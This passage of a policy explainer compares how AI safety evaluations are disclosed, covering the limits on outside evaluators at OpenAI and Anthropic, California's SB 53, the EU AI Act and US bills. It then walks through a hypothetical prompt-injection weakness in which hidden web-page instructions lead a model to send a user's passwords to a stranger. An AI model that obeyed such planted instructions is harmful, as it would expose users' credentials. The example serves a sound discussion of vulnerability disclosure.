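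In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), safety researchers said that this falls short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that such work has no established standards and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

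Employees' freedom to talk to evaluators was already in dispute. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI said in October that it had dismissed three safety researchers for breaking rules on sensitive information, and that the three rejected that account and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety.

SE Gyges (2026) raises a more basic objection in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Gyges also points to social ties between METR's staff and AI companies. A bank can't dismiss its government examiners, so Anthropic's comparison with them describes the evaluators' access better than their power. Anthropic set a target of 15 December to propose how governments could support embedded evaluators' access, funding and independence.

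These evaluators have nevertheless told the public more about their terms than CAISI has. A government agency could adopt the same practice by stating in each report whether the developer asked for cuts and whether those cuts affected the conclusions. It could do this without revealing any test questions.

### What laws and bills would publish

Laws could turn voluntary disclosures into duties, but the main ones so far don't create a named ranking.

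| Law or bill | Status in early December 2026 | What the public gets | What only officials or developers get |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Developers' own summaries of risk assessments for new frontier models | Summaries of risks from models used internally, and incident reports |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | In force; the Commission gained enforcement powers over general-purpose models in August 2026 | Summaries of risk assessments, where needed to assess or reduce serious risks | Full model reports and technical documents |
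| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Introduced in the Senate in September 2025; not enacted | No guaranteed score for each model | Formal test reports for developers, and recommendations for Congress |

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a summary of the results of their catastrophic risk assessments by the time they release a new frontier model, and to state how much outside evaluators were involved. Developers can redact trade secrets and information that would endanger security, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million.

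Developers send California's emergency services office information about their internal models, normally every three months. They must also report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days, and these reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From January 2027, the office must publish an anonymised, pooled summary of incidents each year. Californians will therefore learn more from named reports about released models than from official reports about incidents.

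The EU gives regulators more detail than it gives the public. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter promise to send the European Commission a full report on each of their most capable models, and to publish a summary of the results and safeguards if this is necessary to assess or reduce serious risks. They can remove commercially sensitive information and anything that would weaken the safeguards from the summary, or skip it if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe. The AI Act also requires officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential information they receive.

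Readers can't reliably compare models using the California or EU summaries, because developers can choose different tests and describe the results in different ways. Bank stress tests, by contrast, put every bank through the same main scenario. Turning the summaries into a useful table would require a shared set of tests.

The American Risk Evaluation Act would make testing compulsory but keep much of it private, so customers might never see the results. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed that the Energy Department run classified tests of advanced AI systems. Developers that released a system without taking part would face fines of at least $1 million a day.

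Two less forceful bills focus more on building the government's ability to test than on publishing scores. The Future of AI Innovation Act of 2024 would have given CAISI's predecessor a permanent legal basis while keeping its tests voluntary. A Senate committee approved it in July 2024, but it expired with that Congress in January 2025. The TEST AI Act, which senators introduced in 2023 and again in 2025, would have NIST and the Energy Department develop facilities and standards for testing AI, but it has not become law. An agency with a permanent legal basis would be harder to close, but it could still keep its results private unless Congress set a rule on publication.

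The 2026 House bill for civilian-led oversight, which Trahan co-sponsored, could change who decides on disclosure, even if the tests stayed the same.

### One weakness under four reporting rules

Suppose government testers examine an unreleased model on 1 March. They find that hidden instructions in a web page can make the model send a user's passwords to a stranger, and the attack works in 40 of 100 attempts. The developer repairs the model by 15 March, and the attack then works in 2 of 100. The developer releases the model on 1 April.

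The table compares four rules. Under delayed publication, the agency publishes when the repaired model comes out, or on 31 May if the developer hasn't repaired it.

| | Named ranking | Secret report | Delayed publication | Summary with restricted annex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its score, on 2 March | The full attack, on 2 March | The full attack, on 2 March | The full attack, on 2 March |
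| Buyers | The developer's name and 40%, on 10 March | Nothing | Both scores, on 1 April | On 1 April, that testers found a serious weakness and confirmed the repair |
| Rival developers | The same as buyers | Nothing | Both scores and a general description, on 1 April | The attack method, on 1 April, if they can read the annex |
| Legislators | The same as buyers | Nothing, unless they ask | The same as buyers | The annex, on 1 April |
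| Attackers | On 10 March, that the developer's safeguards may be weak | Nothing, unless the report leaks | Both scores, after the repair | On 1 April, that the weakness existed |

The named ranking gives the earliest public warning, but buyers can't use the model yet. Attackers might try similar tricks on the developer's older models, which are already on sale. The ranking may also become unfair to the developer. If the agency accepted one submission every four months, as NIST does for face recognition, the 40% score could stay in the table until July, even though customers had received the repaired version in April.

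The secret report gives the developer what it needs to fix the weakness without helping attackers. But a rival might have the same weakness and never hear about it. Buyers also couldn't tell this developer, which fixed the problem in two weeks, from one that ignored a similar warning.

Delayed publication works best in this case. Buyers can see that the weakness was serious and that the repair worked, and other developers learn what to look for. The summary with an annex is safer if the same attack works on several companies' models, because those companies can see the method before the public does. Buyers learn less from it, since "repaired" could mean that the attack still succeeds 2% of the time or 15%.

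The result changes if the developer releases the model on 1 April without repairing it. Under the secret report, customers would start using it without any warning. Under delayed publication, they wouldn't be warned until 31 May, so the agency would need a rule for issuing a general warning on the release date. For an open-weight model, whose downloaded copies the developer can't repair, the agency would have to warn the public before release or have the power to delay the release.
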